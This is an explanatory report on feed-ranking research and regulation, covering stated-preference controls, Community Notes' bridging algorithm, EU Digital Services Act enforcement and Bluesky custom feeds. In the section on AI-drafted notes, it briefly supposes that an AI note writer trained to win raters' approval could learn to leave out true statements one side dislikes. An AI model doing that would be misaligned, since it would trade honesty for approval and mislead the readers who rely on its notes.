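Suppose a nurse's post about winning an award is rated 5 for caring and 4 for achievement. For a user who weights caring at 1 and achievement at −0.5, the post scores 5 − 2 = 3. For a user who swaps those weights, it scores 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. A post that expresses none of the chosen values scores zero, so a user who sets mostly positive weights will see more posts that express values and less small talk.

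In the first experiment, 141 Americans completed a questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of unlabelled feeds built from their own X posts, one ranked by a value they held strongly and the other in X's order. When asked which feed contained more of that value, they chose correctly 76.1% of the time. The rate was 90% for caring but 47%, no better than chance, for avoiding upsetting other people.

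In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Some could move only one slider, others up to five, and others all 19. Overall, participants picked out their own feed 63.4% of the time. The rate was 72.6% for people who had moved one slider and 61.5% for those who had moved more than one.

Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell the feed they had designed from X's, they truly recognised it in about 52% of trials in the first experiment and 27% in the second. These tests did not measure whether people preferred the feeds they had designed or would want to keep them.

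Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the order of posts in the new feeds was almost uncorrelated with X's order (0.06). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. But X also predicts which subjects interest a person, while the sliders ignore subjects, and someone who values caring may still want football scores.

### Collecting reflections during browsing

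Both systems rely on users to know what they want and to remember to say so. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension that helps people work out what they want as they watch Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed.

The user names a subject and chooses "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands the subject into a list of the kinds of video it covers. YouTube loads videos shortly before it shows them, which gives Compass time to check each one. Compass describes the video from its title, other details and three still images, then compares the description with the list. If a video clearly matches an "Avoid" subject, Compass removes it. If the match is doubtful, Compass asks the user whether the video fits the subject and revises the list. It also suggests new preferences, for example after the user dislikes a video, and periodically summarises what the user has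 been watching.

YouTube keeps learning from the user's behaviour, which can pull the feed away from their stated wishes. When fewer than 6% of the videos in the feed over a 48-hour period match a "See More" subject, Compass searches for such videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them so that YouTube will recommend more. If this doesn't work, Compass inserts videos directly into the feed. People who game rankings also use fake engagement, but Compass aims to change only the user's own feed.

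The researchers tested Compass on 15 people, who used it for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight had the full system. The other seven used a version that required them to open a separate page to revise their preferences or realign the feed.

| Average per person | Compass | Separate page |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions to preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos matching "See More" subjects | 49% | 20% |
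| Share of watch time on those videos | 59% | 21% |

The seven people with the separate page made one revision in total, and one of them forgot the system existed. This is evidence that where a control appears affects whether people use it. Compass users also felt more in control of their feeds. They rated their time as better spent and their scrolling as more purposeful, but neither difference was statistically significant.

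Barua and colleagues call the results suggestive because the sample was small and consisted mostly of young people recruited through personal contacts. Participants mostly asked for topics, such as the Champions League or New York restaurants, and seldom mentioned compulsive use or the variety of their feeds. Compass brought feeds closer to what people said they wanted, but there is less evidence that it identified what they would want on reflection.

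### Profiles written jointly by user and AI

A system can also draft a description of the user's tastes for the user to correct. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Authoring the Self*, tried this on MovieLens for eight weeks. An AI model wrote short summaries of what each person had recently enjoyed, had long enjoyed and had long disliked. When it later updated a summary, it took the person's edits into account.

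Only 216 of 1,775 active users (12%) edited their summaries, although the site announced the feature in a pop-up and put a button on the home page. They kept nearly two thirds of the sentences about films they had long enjoyed, but deleted or completely rewrote more than half of those about their dislikes. One user replaced a claim that they disliked strong female characters with "Reality TV is garbage".

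The researchers had checked 100 sets of summaries and found that 98% accurately described the patterns in the ratings. But a profile can describe the ratings accurately and still be wrong about the person. One user, for example, had rated films after watching them with other people, so the ratings did not reflect that user's own taste.

People who edited their profiles went on to view and rate more films than people who did not. The researchers adjusted for earlier activity, but the study had no control group, so the people who edited may simply have been keener on films. Those who edited once also viewed a narrower range of films, though those who edited more often did not. The edits did not change the recommendations, so the study cannot show whether correcting a profile improves a feed.

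### Controls on the large platforms

YouTube now offers something close to these prototypes. Since October 2026, users have been able to describe a subject or mood and save the result as a separate feed. They can keep three such feeds, or eight with a paid subscription (Sharma, 2026, *YouTube's latest trick lets you build a custom feed*). *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the feature grew out of an earlier test in which some users told an AI chatbot what they wanted to see.

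Rijo (2026) adds in *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members* that the feature works only in English for signed-in viewers in the United States, and that a request expires after 30 days without use. The expiry could matter a lot, since people in the Compass study lost track of their preferences within ten days when nothing reminded them. YouTube is still tracking how the feature affects creators' views and revenue.

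Instagram extended its topic controls to its main feed in June 2026, but users cannot ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Later that month it tested new ways to reach the controls. Hutchinson (2026) thought these still failed to meet some of users' biggest requests (*Instagram tests more algorithm controls*). In December Instagram gave American teenagers a way to opt out of the algorithm, the first change under a legal settlement over social media harms (Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*).

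Research on older controls, such as buttons for seeing less of something, suggests that few people will use the new ones. Carroll and colleagues cite findings that people rarely use such buttons and that the buttons often don't work. Barua and colleagues report that even on platforms where people can build their own feeds, only a small fraction ever do.

### How far TikTok users can change their feeds

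Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested whether TikTok responds when a user loses interest in a subject. They ran simulated accounts in TikTok's phone app and found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts. This let them start several accounts with the same history and have each behave differently.

Each original account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 videos, and then watched every video on that subject among the next 200 in its main feed. The subject made up 38% to 45% of those 200 videos. In a first test with cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that skipped them, and under 5% for copies that marked them "Not Interested", about the same as for accounts with no history.

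The researchers then ran the full experiment five times for each subject. After 200 videos of skipping or marking, some accounts began watching videos on the subject again while others kept rejecting them. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the accounts that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the subject.

| Runs out of five | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
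| "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Relapse after skipping | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Relapse after "Not Interested" | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The button works, and its effect often lasts after an account's behaviour changes. But users have to find it in the share menu or by pressing and holding on a video, and few would press it as persistently as the simulated accounts did. On the other hand, these accounts watched each video before rejecting it, so TikTok may respond more strongly to someone who presses the button at once.

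The relapses are harder to interpret. A feed that shows more cooking videos when someone starts watching them again may be doing what that person wants. But for someone trying to give up gambling, the same response puts a moment of weakness ahead of an earlier, more considered request. TikTok can't easily use viewing behaviour to tell these cases apart, which is a good reason to let users say that a request should stand whatever they watch later.

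### Defaults, wording and errors

A control that few people use will do little for a platform as a whole. Suppose 12% of users, the share who edited their MovieLens profiles, ask for less hostility and then see half as many hostile posts. If they use the platform as much as everyone else, total exposure to hostile posts falls by only 6%. The people who ask may also be the ones who minded hostility most and were already avoiding it.

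People who do use a control may struggle to describe what they want. One participant in the Compass study didn't know whether their preferences were too vague. Another expected the feed to split its videos evenly among several subjects, but it didn't. CTRL-Rec can't follow such a request either, because it scores each item separately and has no rule for the mix of subjects.

Language models also make mistakes, which matter most when a user wants to avoid something rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 videos are about betting, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It removes 18 betting videos and 49 that aren't about betting. The user never sees those 49, so they can't correct the mistakes. Compass reduces this problem by prompting the user about doubtful cases, but the prompts interrupt them.

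### Requests for a one-sided feed

A user can ask for opposing views, but can just as easily ask for posts that show their own party is right. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by users' stated preferences, the share of like-minded political content rose. Compass did not significantly change the variety of people's feeds, but its study is weak evidence about politics because it had only 15 participants, who mostly asked for hobbies and entertainment.

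Typed requests address two of Pariser's complaints about the filter bubble, because users choose the filter and can see what it is meant to do. They also bring feeds closer to the "Daily Me" that worried Sunstein, in which readers see only what they asked for. A platform could reserve part of each feed for other material, or refuse certain requests, such as one for dieting videos from someone with an eating disorder. Either step would override what users explicitly asked for, which is harder to defend than overriding preferences inferred from their clicks.

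## Ranking by approval across opposed groups

Re-ranking a feed by what each user asks for can make it more one-sided. Bridging-based ranking instead aims to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides, usually by favouring items that win approval from people who normally disagree. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) calls this pattern "diverse approval" and uses "bridging" for anything that increases such understanding and trust.

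Suppose 60 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning users see the same three posts:

| Post | Likes from the left | Likes from the right | Total likes | Lower approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a right-wing leader | 54 (90%) | 2 (5%) | 56 | 5% |
| Guide to claiming flood relief | 30 (50%) | 20 (50%) | 50 | 50% |
| Attack on a left-wing leader | 3 (5%) | 36 (90%) | 39 | 5% |

Ranking by total likes puts the attack on the right-wing leader first, because the left has more users. A feed that predicts each user's likes separately would show each side the attack on the other. A simple bridging rule ranks each post by the lower of its two approval rates, which puts the guide first.

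Ovadya and Thorburn stress that approval does not require agreement. A conservative may like a liberal's post about taxes because it treats the conservative case fairly. They also distinguish bridging from showing people more posts from the other side, which some research suggests can make relations worse. They concede that there is limited evidence that diverse approval produces understanding or trust. The most extensive test of the idea so far is Community Notes on X, which uses diverse approval to choose corrections rather than to rank posts.

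### How Community Notes scores a note

Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if it does well with raters of different viewpoints. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm, which they developed at Twitter when the feature still had that name. It models each rating, from 0 for not helpful to 1 for helpful, as a sum:

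predicted rating = constant + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The constant reflects how generous raters are overall, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note term is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for the other three terms, and it is the note's score.

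The system estimates viewpoint scores from the ratings alone, with no labels for who is on the left or right. It finds the numbers that best reproduce those ratings, so people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar scores.

In a simplified example, three raters have a viewpoint of −1 and a fourth has a viewpoint of +1, based on their earlier ratings of many other notes. The constant is 0.2, and all four are equally generous, so their rater terms are zero.

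| | Viewpoint | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cal | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dee | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Note's viewpoint** | | −0.50 | 0.17 |
| **Note term** | | 0.30 | 0.63 |

Three of the four raters found each note helpful, so a simple vote would treat the notes alike. But viewpoint fully explains Note A's ratings. The model predicts 0.2 + 0.30 + (−1 × −0.50) = 1 for Ann, Ben and Cal, and 0.2 + 0.30 + (1 × −0.50) = 0 for Dee. Note B's support came from both sides, so more of it counts towards the note term. With two viewpoints like these, the note term is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus the constant, so Dee counts as much as the other three together.

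The threshold for showing a note was 0.40 in 2022. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that it is still 0.40 and that the note's viewpoint must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Note A fails both tests. Community Notes' official documentation, *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), describes a higher threshold for notes that get "incorrect" ratings from raters whom the model would not expect to give them. X locks a note's status two weeks after the note is written.

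Note B would not appear yet either, because it has too few ratings. The model penalises large note terms five times as heavily as large viewpoint scores, so that it explains as much as it can by viewpoint first. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero:

note term = average adjusted rating × number of ratings / (number of ratings + 9)

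An average of 0.63 from four ratings gives a note term of 0.19. If later ratings keep the average at 0.63, the note needs 16 ratings in total to reach 0.40. The penalty keeps X from publishing a note based on a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but it also delays good notes.

### Effects on belief and sharing

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm in surveys of Twitter users. In the first, people who saw a note it had chosen were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by a supermajority vote, the figure was 22%. Republicans rated the algorithm's notes about 10 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats about three points. However, the team used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate the performance of the one chosen. In a later survey, which also included notes that scored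 too low for public display, the reduction was 26%.

Twitter then showed notes to a random group of users as they browsed. These users were 25% to 34% less likely than users who did not see the notes to like or retweet the same tweets. Later studies compared posts before and after a note appeared, or compared posts that had notes with similar posts that did not. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one study found a 46% fall in reposts, and another found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Users were also more likely to delete their own posts after a note appeared on them.

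Notes often arrive too late to affect a post's total reach much. Laprevotte puts the average delay at 26 hours, and cites findings that about 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened before its note appears. If reposts follow the same pattern, a note that cuts the remaining reposts by 46% prevents only about 9% of the total. Professional fact-checkers can be slower. During the 2022 US midterms, their median delay was four days after a false story first appeared.

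### Why few notes are ever shown

X shows about 9% of the notes that volunteers and AI systems propose. Some of the rest are wrong, badly written or unnecessary, so the low figure is not necessarily a failure. But Laprevotte examined about 530,000 undecided notes that had met every requirement except the 0.40 threshold, and found that a third had good enough ratings and only needed more of them. Of the older notes in that third, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

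Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of several notes X has already published. Applied to past data, the rule would have published about 36,000 more notes. Raters judged these additional notes about as good as the ones X published but the rule missed. Notes published by both X and the rule would have appeared only about an hour sooner under the rule, so the main gain is in the number of notes.

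*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that X later withdrew 30% of the notes it had displayed between November 2022 and July 2024, after further ratings changed their status.

Other platforms have copied the approach. YouTube announced a pilot in June 2024. Meta introduced notes in the United States in April 2025 as it ended professional fact-checking there, and TikTok then added notes alongside its fact-checkers, according to ISD's *The trust-consensus paradox*. Laprevotte reports that Meta publishes only 6% of proposed notes and that the company considered the system too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries. Meta's help page *Community Notes* lists 16 Latin American countries where the company is beginning tests.

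### Notes drafted by AI

Since September 2025, outsiders have been able to run AI systems that propose notes on X, though human volunteers still decide which notes appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, describe the largest of these systems, the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using 22% of raters' ratings. It needs fewer ratings because it predicts which posts are likely to earn a successful note and deletes its own notes when early ratings are poor. The number of notes shown each day, including those written by people and by AI, rose by 86% in about a year.

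AI has led to many more notes but not many more raters. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, submitted notes grew by 59% while ratings per note fell by 35%. These figures imply that total ratings rose by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03).

The Community Writer also learns from past ratings what volunteers find helpful. This should make its notes clearer and better sourced, but a system trained to win approval could also learn to avoid true statements that one side dislikes. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another, but it could equally mean that nobody else was interested in the post.

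### From notes to whole feeds

A platform could apply the same model to likes or replies, score each post by the approval that viewpoint does not explain, and add that score to the ordinary ranking score. Ovadya and Thorburn report that internal Facebook documents released by whistleblower Frances Haugen mention experiments with such signals. X began a small pilot in July 2025 to find posts with "ideas, insights, and opinions that bridge perspectives", according to Dataconomy's *X wants Community Notes to find good posts* (2025).

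Likes are harder to interpret than ratings of notes. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, whereas a like may express agreement, amusement or loyalty to a friend. Posts are also shown mostly to people predicted to engage with them. If a post has 500 likes from users on the left and none from users on the right, those on the right may have disliked it or never seen it. To find out, the platform would have to show the post to a sample of people from each side, or predict their reactions with a language model, as in the *Diverse Approval* arm of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

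Another difficulty is that a feed that rewarded only diverse approval could fill up with pleasant trivia and leave political discussion no better. People of every political persuasion like cat videos, for example. Ovadya and Thorburn therefore treat diverse approval as one signal among several. A platform could apply it only when comparing posts about public affairs, so that a fair-minded post about immigration competes with an inflammatory one rather than with a cat video.

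They also acknowledge that bridging may reduce engagement in the short term, which makes it harder to sustain when platforms compete for attention. They think better retention and lower moderation costs might make up for this, but do not show it.

### Agreement is not truth

People on both sides can share a mistake. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority that is common on both the left and the right. A post expressing that prejudice could score well on diverse approval. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that a platform may need further rules to exclude such posts.

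Agreement has so far been a fairly good guide to the accuracy of notes. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. This is encouraging because vaccines were a divisive subject, but the result covers only that subject and does not measure how many accurate notes X failed to show. The designers deliberately accepted that some good notes would be missed because they thought publishing a bad one would do more harm, so the absence of a note is poor evidence that a post is true.

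### Divisive subjects and minority views

Accurate notes are most likely to fail where the two sides disagree most. Suppose 95% of one side and 20% of the other find a correct note helpful. Calculated as in the earlier example, its note term is (0.95 + 0.20) / 2 − 0.2 = 0.375, just below the threshold, however many people rate it. A party could keep corrections off its false claims if its supporters reliably rated those corrections unhelpful.

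In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) studied 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, together with data on political divisions in 13 countries. They concluded that the system undermoderates polarizing content because of its design. Wojcik and colleagues had recognized that the system might work well only on trivial topics, but said that in practice it had produced good notes on contentious political and health subjects. Both findings can be right, since a system can correct some divisive posts and still miss the most divisive ones.

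The same rule could hold back unpopular causes if it were applied to a whole feed. Sunstein says the antislavery movement benefited from enclaves of like-minded people, and it would have won little approval from slaveholders. Some critics argue that societies need destructive conflict in order to change, and others that certain groups do not deserve bridging. Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging aims to improve conflict rather than end it, and that engagement ranking also decides which causes get attention, with much less scrutiny. Their reply is a good reason to test bridging, but it leaves open which divides a platform should try to bridge.

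### Countries with more than one divide

Community Notes represents each rater's viewpoint as a position on a single line. Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second dimension barely improved the model's predictions, reducing its typical error from 0.076 to 0.073, but their data came from an early pilot in the United States. In Belgium, people divide by language as well as between left and right. If the line captures left and right, a note that Dutch speakers on the left and right like but French speakers reject could appear to have support across the country's divisions.

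X now runs separate models for places where notes are well established, places where they are new, and certain topics, so the main line of division can differ between models, though each still has only one. Polis, a public consultation tool that Taiwan's government has used, instead sorts participants into two to five groups by how they vote and highlights statements that all the groups support. More groups would represent a divided country better, but fewer items would satisfy all of them, and each group would need enough raters.

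### Strategic raters

Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that X displayed on a post by the account Shadow of Ezra. The account asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and about a day later the note lost its "helpful" status. The campaign may not have caused this, since X withdraws nearly a third of displayed notes. But the journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this account and one other, and Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes they had targeted.

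People can also fake agreement. An account could rate notes as a conservative would until the model gave it a conservative viewpoint score, then approve notes that favour the left. Its approval would then appear to come from the other side and carry more weight than a left-wing account's.

To resist manipulation, the 2022 system first estimated which notes were helpful, then discarded raters whose early ratings matched those estimates less than 66% of the time, and ran the model again. This filter and a similar test for note writers removed about half of all raters. The filtering slows manipulation because an attacker must first build a good record, but it can also exclude honest people who often disagree with the consensus.

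Ovadya and Thorburn reply that people already use fake accounts to attack engagement ranking, and that nobody yet knows whether bridging is easier or harder to manipulate. Outsiders can investigate this on X because the company publishes its notes, ratings and code. Meta and TikTok do not release comparable data, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

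## Who decides what a feed optimises

Survey-based ranking, typed requests and bridging all depend on a company choosing to use them. X, TikTok and Meta set their own ranking objectives and can change them without asking users. Regulators and courts have begun to limit this power, and some researchers want to let outsiders supply the ranking instead.

### Why a company may keep a worse objective

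Most large social platforms earn most of their income from advertising, so they lose income when people spend less time in the feed. Suppose a platform earns $100 billion a year from advertisements and shows them at a fixed rate per minute. A ranking that cuts time spent by 1% would cost it about $1 billion a year, even if users were happier. The loss would be smaller if showing fewer advertisements raised the price of each one.

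Competition can make the loss larger. Suppose the new ranking cuts the time users spend on a platform by 1% if every platform adopts it, but by 3% if only one does, because some users leave for a rival's more tempting feed. A company might accept a 1% loss but not a 3% one. A law requiring all the platforms to adopt the ranking would keep the loss at 1%, which is a good economic argument for regulation.

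Companies also see the drawbacks of a better ranking sooner than its benefits, as Facebook's two-year test of its quality terms showed. A manager with quarterly targets may not wait that long. Long tests can also be hard to defend. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok withheld a protection against repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of users. An internal review found that the group included a 16-year-old who later took his own life.

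Platform owners may have aims besides profit. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter's engineers had boosted Elon Musk's posts after one of his posts drew fewer views than one by President Biden. Better evidence about what users value would not have prevented this.

Some improvements barely reduce engagement or even increase it. Examples are Meta's interest survey for Reels and one of the bridging rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, though the latter had this result only on X and not on Facebook. Companies have a commercial reason to adopt such changes. Legal pressure matters more for changes that reduce the time people spend on a platform, or that its owner dislikes.

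### What the Digital Services Act requires

The law professor Peers (2026) explains that the EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to the largest platforms, those that about 10% or more of the EU's population use each month. The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Four of the Act's duties apply directly to feeds.

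| Duty | What the platform must do | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Article 27) | State the main ranking criteria, the reasons for their relative importance and any options for changing them | What users know |
| Alternative feed (Article 38) | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling | What users can choose |
| Risk management (Articles 34 and 35) | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and mental health | The ranking objective |
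| Data access (Article 40) | Give researchers data for studying those risks | What outsiders can check |

Article 27 also applies to smaller platforms, except those run by the very smallest companies. It requires platforms to explain their recommender systems in plain language. It doesn't require them to publish the numerical weights, although X has done so. Those weights can determine whether a provocative post ranks above a holiday photograph, so a company could comply and still leave users unable to predict how posts will be ranked.

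Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's behaviour. A feed without profiling can be chronological, but it can also show the most popular posts, which still means ranking by other people's engagement. The company may keep the profiled feed as the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users permanently choose a feed without profiling, because its apps kept returning them to the profiled one.

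Only the risk duties cover what a feed optimises, and the company itself makes the first assessment. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 assessment. TikTok acknowledged that repeated viewing of permitted videos could harm well-being. But it gave one set of ratings to a broad category that also included dangerous challenges and contact with other users, so readers cannot tell how it rated the risk from recommendations.

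TikTok's main safeguard breaks up runs of similar videos, but the company does not say in its report how much repetition it allows. It rated the remaining risk "Medium", partly because of how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules. Isola points out that the safeguard deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals cannot show whether it works.

Data access could let outsiders check such claims. Hartmann and colleagues also recommend using the Act to study echo chambers in countries with several political parties.

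### Enforcement by December 2026

X is the only one of the three companies that the Commission has fined under the Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes the €120 million fine, imposed in December 2025, as a penalty for breaching transparency duties concerning X's misleading blue checkmark, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern ranking. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the breaches. It has imposed larger fines on two shopping platforms, €200 million on Temu and €550 million on AliExpress.

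In January 2026 the European Commission widened a separate investigation into how X manages the risks of its recommender systems, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission's list of enforcement actions showed no finding on this by November 6.

The European Commission has issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta that bear on ranking. These are accusations, which the companies can answer before any final decision. In February 2026 the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July the Commission made similar findings about Facebook and Instagram and said that Meta should make its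 recommender system "less engagement-oriented" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The Commission's latest finding against Meta, on December 3, concerned scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

On November 6, the Commission accused TikTok of drawing users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Officials told journalists that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking before. They chose to examine videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because the alleged harm comes from repetition. According to Martin, the Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users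 explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time.

That remedy would bring the law close to the proposals for ranking by stated preference, and it shares their weaknesses. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that few users adopt controls. Some of those who do would ask for the dieting videos that worry the Commission.

Outsiders cannot easily check the Commission's evidence. Officials said they had analysed about 20,000 videos and that TikTok's "not interested" button stops working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the button's effect often lasts. The results may be compatible, since they tested other subjects, but this is hard to confirm because the Commission keeps its methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. It also presumes that evidence in its cases should stay confidential. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*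 (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the public saw the X decision only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it.

Critics also question whether the Act lets the Commission demand these changes. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the July finding against Meta contestable and argues that the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism. A court may have to decide whether "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigation can include changing the ranking objective.

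The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, could settle part of this by forbidding platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. The word "solely" leaves a large loophole, because a platform could comply by giving other signals, such as survey answers, a negligible weight. To close it, the law would have to specify how much those signals must count, or regulators would have to test what children see.

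### American law and the free-speech objection

The United States has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act, and two protections make feeds hard to regulate there. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. The First Amendment limits government control of speech, which can include a platform's selection of posts.

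The two protections can conflict. If a recommendation is the platform's own speech, the First Amendment may shield it from regulation, but Section 230 may not shield it from lawsuits, because that law covers only content from others. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) when it allowed a lawsuit over the death of a ten-year-old girl to whom TikTok had recommended a video of a choking "challenge". Another appeals court held in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) that Section 230 did bar a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise a mass murderer.

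In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court wrote that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own standards. It left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to how users behave. If it does not, the government could regulate pure engagement ranking more easily than a feed designed around civility or mutual understanding. A law requiring every platform to use bridging would face a much stronger free-speech objection than one letting users turn off personalisation, because it would impose the government's view of which speech deserves attention.

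States have concentrated on children. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025) a federal appeals court declined to block California's ban on giving minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent, partly because whether an algorithm is expressive depends on how it works. Disclosure laws can also fail in court. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the same court found that California probably could not require platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech.

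Lawsuits can produce changes that legislatures have not required, such as Instagram's opt-out for American teenagers. TikTok settled a case in Alabama, but European officials told Martin that the agreement addressed the recommender system in less depth than their own case. Such settlements mostly change the options and defaults for one group of users. When Congress forced ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business, it changed who controlled the feed but set no objective for it.

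### Letting outsiders supply the ranking

A different proposal, known as middleware, would take the choice of objective away from the platform. The platform would store and deliver posts, and users would pick a ranking service from independent providers, which could include newspapers, churches and civil rights groups. The Digital Services Act does not require platforms to admit such providers.

Bluesky has allowed custom feeds since 2023. In *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 people who build these feeds and two developers of the tools they use, and collected data on 88,302 feeds.

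Most of the feeds are simple. Twenty-one of the 24 creators used an outside tool, typically to collect every post that contains a chosen word, hashtag or emoji. Some creators instead keep a list of approved accounts, such as news organisations they have checked. The other three creators had built their own systems. One recommends posts based on who each user follows, and another has had to serve a million people at once during major events.

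Running a feed takes time and sometimes money. Creators block spammers, settle disputes and look for new members, and one sent thousands of messages to promote a feed. A developer whose free tool hosts thousands of feeds relied on about 150 donors, but their money stopped covering the server bills when use surged around the US elections. One of Bluesky's largest news feeds, in which about 2% of posts are advertisements, earned its creator an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 in a year, which would not pay for a professional ranking team.

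Zhou and colleagues counted a feed's subscribers by its likes, because Bluesky does not reveal who has saved a feed. About 44% of the feeds had no subscribers. Among the rest, the median was three, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. Creators tended to stop maintaining feeds that didn't grow. They blamed Bluesky for making feeds hard to discover, and since they rarely heard from readers, they had little idea what to improve. Some feeds look abandoned but still work, because a keyword filter keeps collecting posts after its creator has lost interest. The study did not measure how many feeds lapse.

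Bluesky's official feed also has an advantage over outside feeds because it has long learned from clicks and views that outsiders could not see, although the company has recently begun to share such data. Sharing helps outside feeds compete but gives more people access to data on users' behaviour. As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper, a personalised "For You" feed by an outside developer became the most liked custom feed on the network. An outsider can therefore attract a large audience, but apparently by offering something close to what the big platforms already provide.

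Feed creators also face less scrutiny than large platforms. One creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it saved. Another pointed out that a creator could secretly sell a feed to someone with a political agenda. Publishing each feed's rules would expose such changes, but spammers could also learn which words to use. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing users examples of what a feed includes and leaves out.

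### Whether free choice would increase sorting

Middleware could give people the one-sided news that Sunstein feared. Suppose 70% of the political posts in a platform's ordinary feed come from the user's own side and the rest from the other. If 10% of users switch to a partisan feed with 95% from their own side, the average across all users rises only to 72.5%. But for those who switched, the share of opposing posts falls from 30% to 5%, and they may be the people whose views were already most extreme.

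Other people might choose a feed that shows them fair-minded opponents, but those most hostile to the other side seem least likely to do so. Zhou and colleagues did not measure political sorting, but most of the creators they interviewed ran feeds about art, games, science or other shared interests, which can bring together people who vote differently. These creators volunteered, so they may not be typical. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues gives a better reason to expect some sorting, because ranking by stated preferences made feeds more one-sided.

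Middleware would reduce this risk by limiting what any one owner could do. If a single company ranks posts for everyone, a bias in its formula affects the whole audience, whereas a bias in an outside feed affects only that feed's subscribers. Competing rankings could also reduce the pressure on people to write posts that suit one formula. Both benefits would be small if nearly everyone kept the default feed or switched to the same alternative.
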